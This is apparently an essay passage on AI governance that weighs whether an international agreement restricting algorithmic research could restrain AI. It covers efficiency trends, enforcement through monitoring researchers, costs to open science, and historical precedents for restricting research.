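In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible". He doesn't explain why, but the reason is fairly clear from a comparison with hardware. Governments can, with difficulty, find and confiscate smuggled chips, but they can't make thousands of researchers forget a method or recall every copy of the paper that described it.

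He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If algorithmic efficiency improved 60x a year, the top of the range he cites, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would come within reach of the 16-chip cluster in under five months. At 3x a year, "a few months" looks too pessimistic, but any limit meant to last a decade would still probably need some restrictions on research.

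Scher and colleagues add that sudden jumps in efficiency are a danger too. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3x a year. Another jump of that size might come with little warning. A new approach to AI that needed far less compute could make the whole agreement useless.

Their draft would restrict four kinds of research:

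- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model outside monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

Countries would have to monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and they could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned part. The draft's definition of training methods includes choosing and generating data, which is sensible if better data has brought more progress than better model designs. But officials would then have to supervise how people select text, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary work than designing a new type of network is.

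No one has estimated how much such rules would slow progress, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work. By the formula above, governments would have to hold algorithmic progress to about 22 per cent a year to keep a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today beyond the reach of 16 H100s for 20 years. Even the slowest of the main estimates, for image classifiers in the 2010s, was about 70 per cent a year.

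### Could anyone enforce it?

Unlike a chip, an idea can come from one person with a modest computer. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on an alternative approach to AI might be hard to detect. Barnett's study of past innovations strengthens this objection, because many of the experiments could run on hardware that the agreement leaves unmonitored.

They propose monitoring people as well as machines. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and that probably hundreds are critical to frontier models. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would stop a lot of work without any spying. Inspectors who checked the methods used in monitored training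 runs might also notice new methods.

This would probably slow open research a good deal, but the case is weaker for secret government programmes. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified projects. Without inspections, even an honest government would struggle to prove it had no secret programme. He thinks the small number of top researchers helps, because rivals might notice if several disappeared into secret work.

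Automation could remove that advantage, because tracking human researchers will reveal much less if AI systems can do the research themselves. McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the work on algorithms at Anthropic. Restrictions on people would therefore work best if governments introduced them before such systems existed.

### The cost to open science

Researchers normally publish their methods so that others can check and improve them. The draft would ban some of this publishing, even by universities with no interest in superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that their restrictions would be narrow and would still allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. They expect negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within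 it.

The line between general methods and applications is hard to draw, though. Barnett's list of innovations includes AdamW, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in transformers. Either could help a hospital train a diagnostic model or a company train a chatbot. Allowing such work would let general progress continue, but banning it would affect much of the applied research the draft promises to protect.

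Precedents for restricting research are mixed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the case in 1979 that might have settled it. American export rules restricted encryption techniques until 1996. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which suggests that scientists sometimes accept limits when they share the concern behind them.

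Whether the agreement is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who worries mainly about misuse of current models, would have little reason to accept a ban on publishing better training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't have the political will for such an agreement today.

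Barnett therefore recommends cheaper steps that would keep a future ban possible: tracking existing chips, keeping chip production in a few countries, developing ways to monitor how people use chips, and talking to China. These steps could all help inspectors enforce a limit. None of them slows algorithmic progress, so the longer governments wait to agree on a limit, the lower it would have to be.
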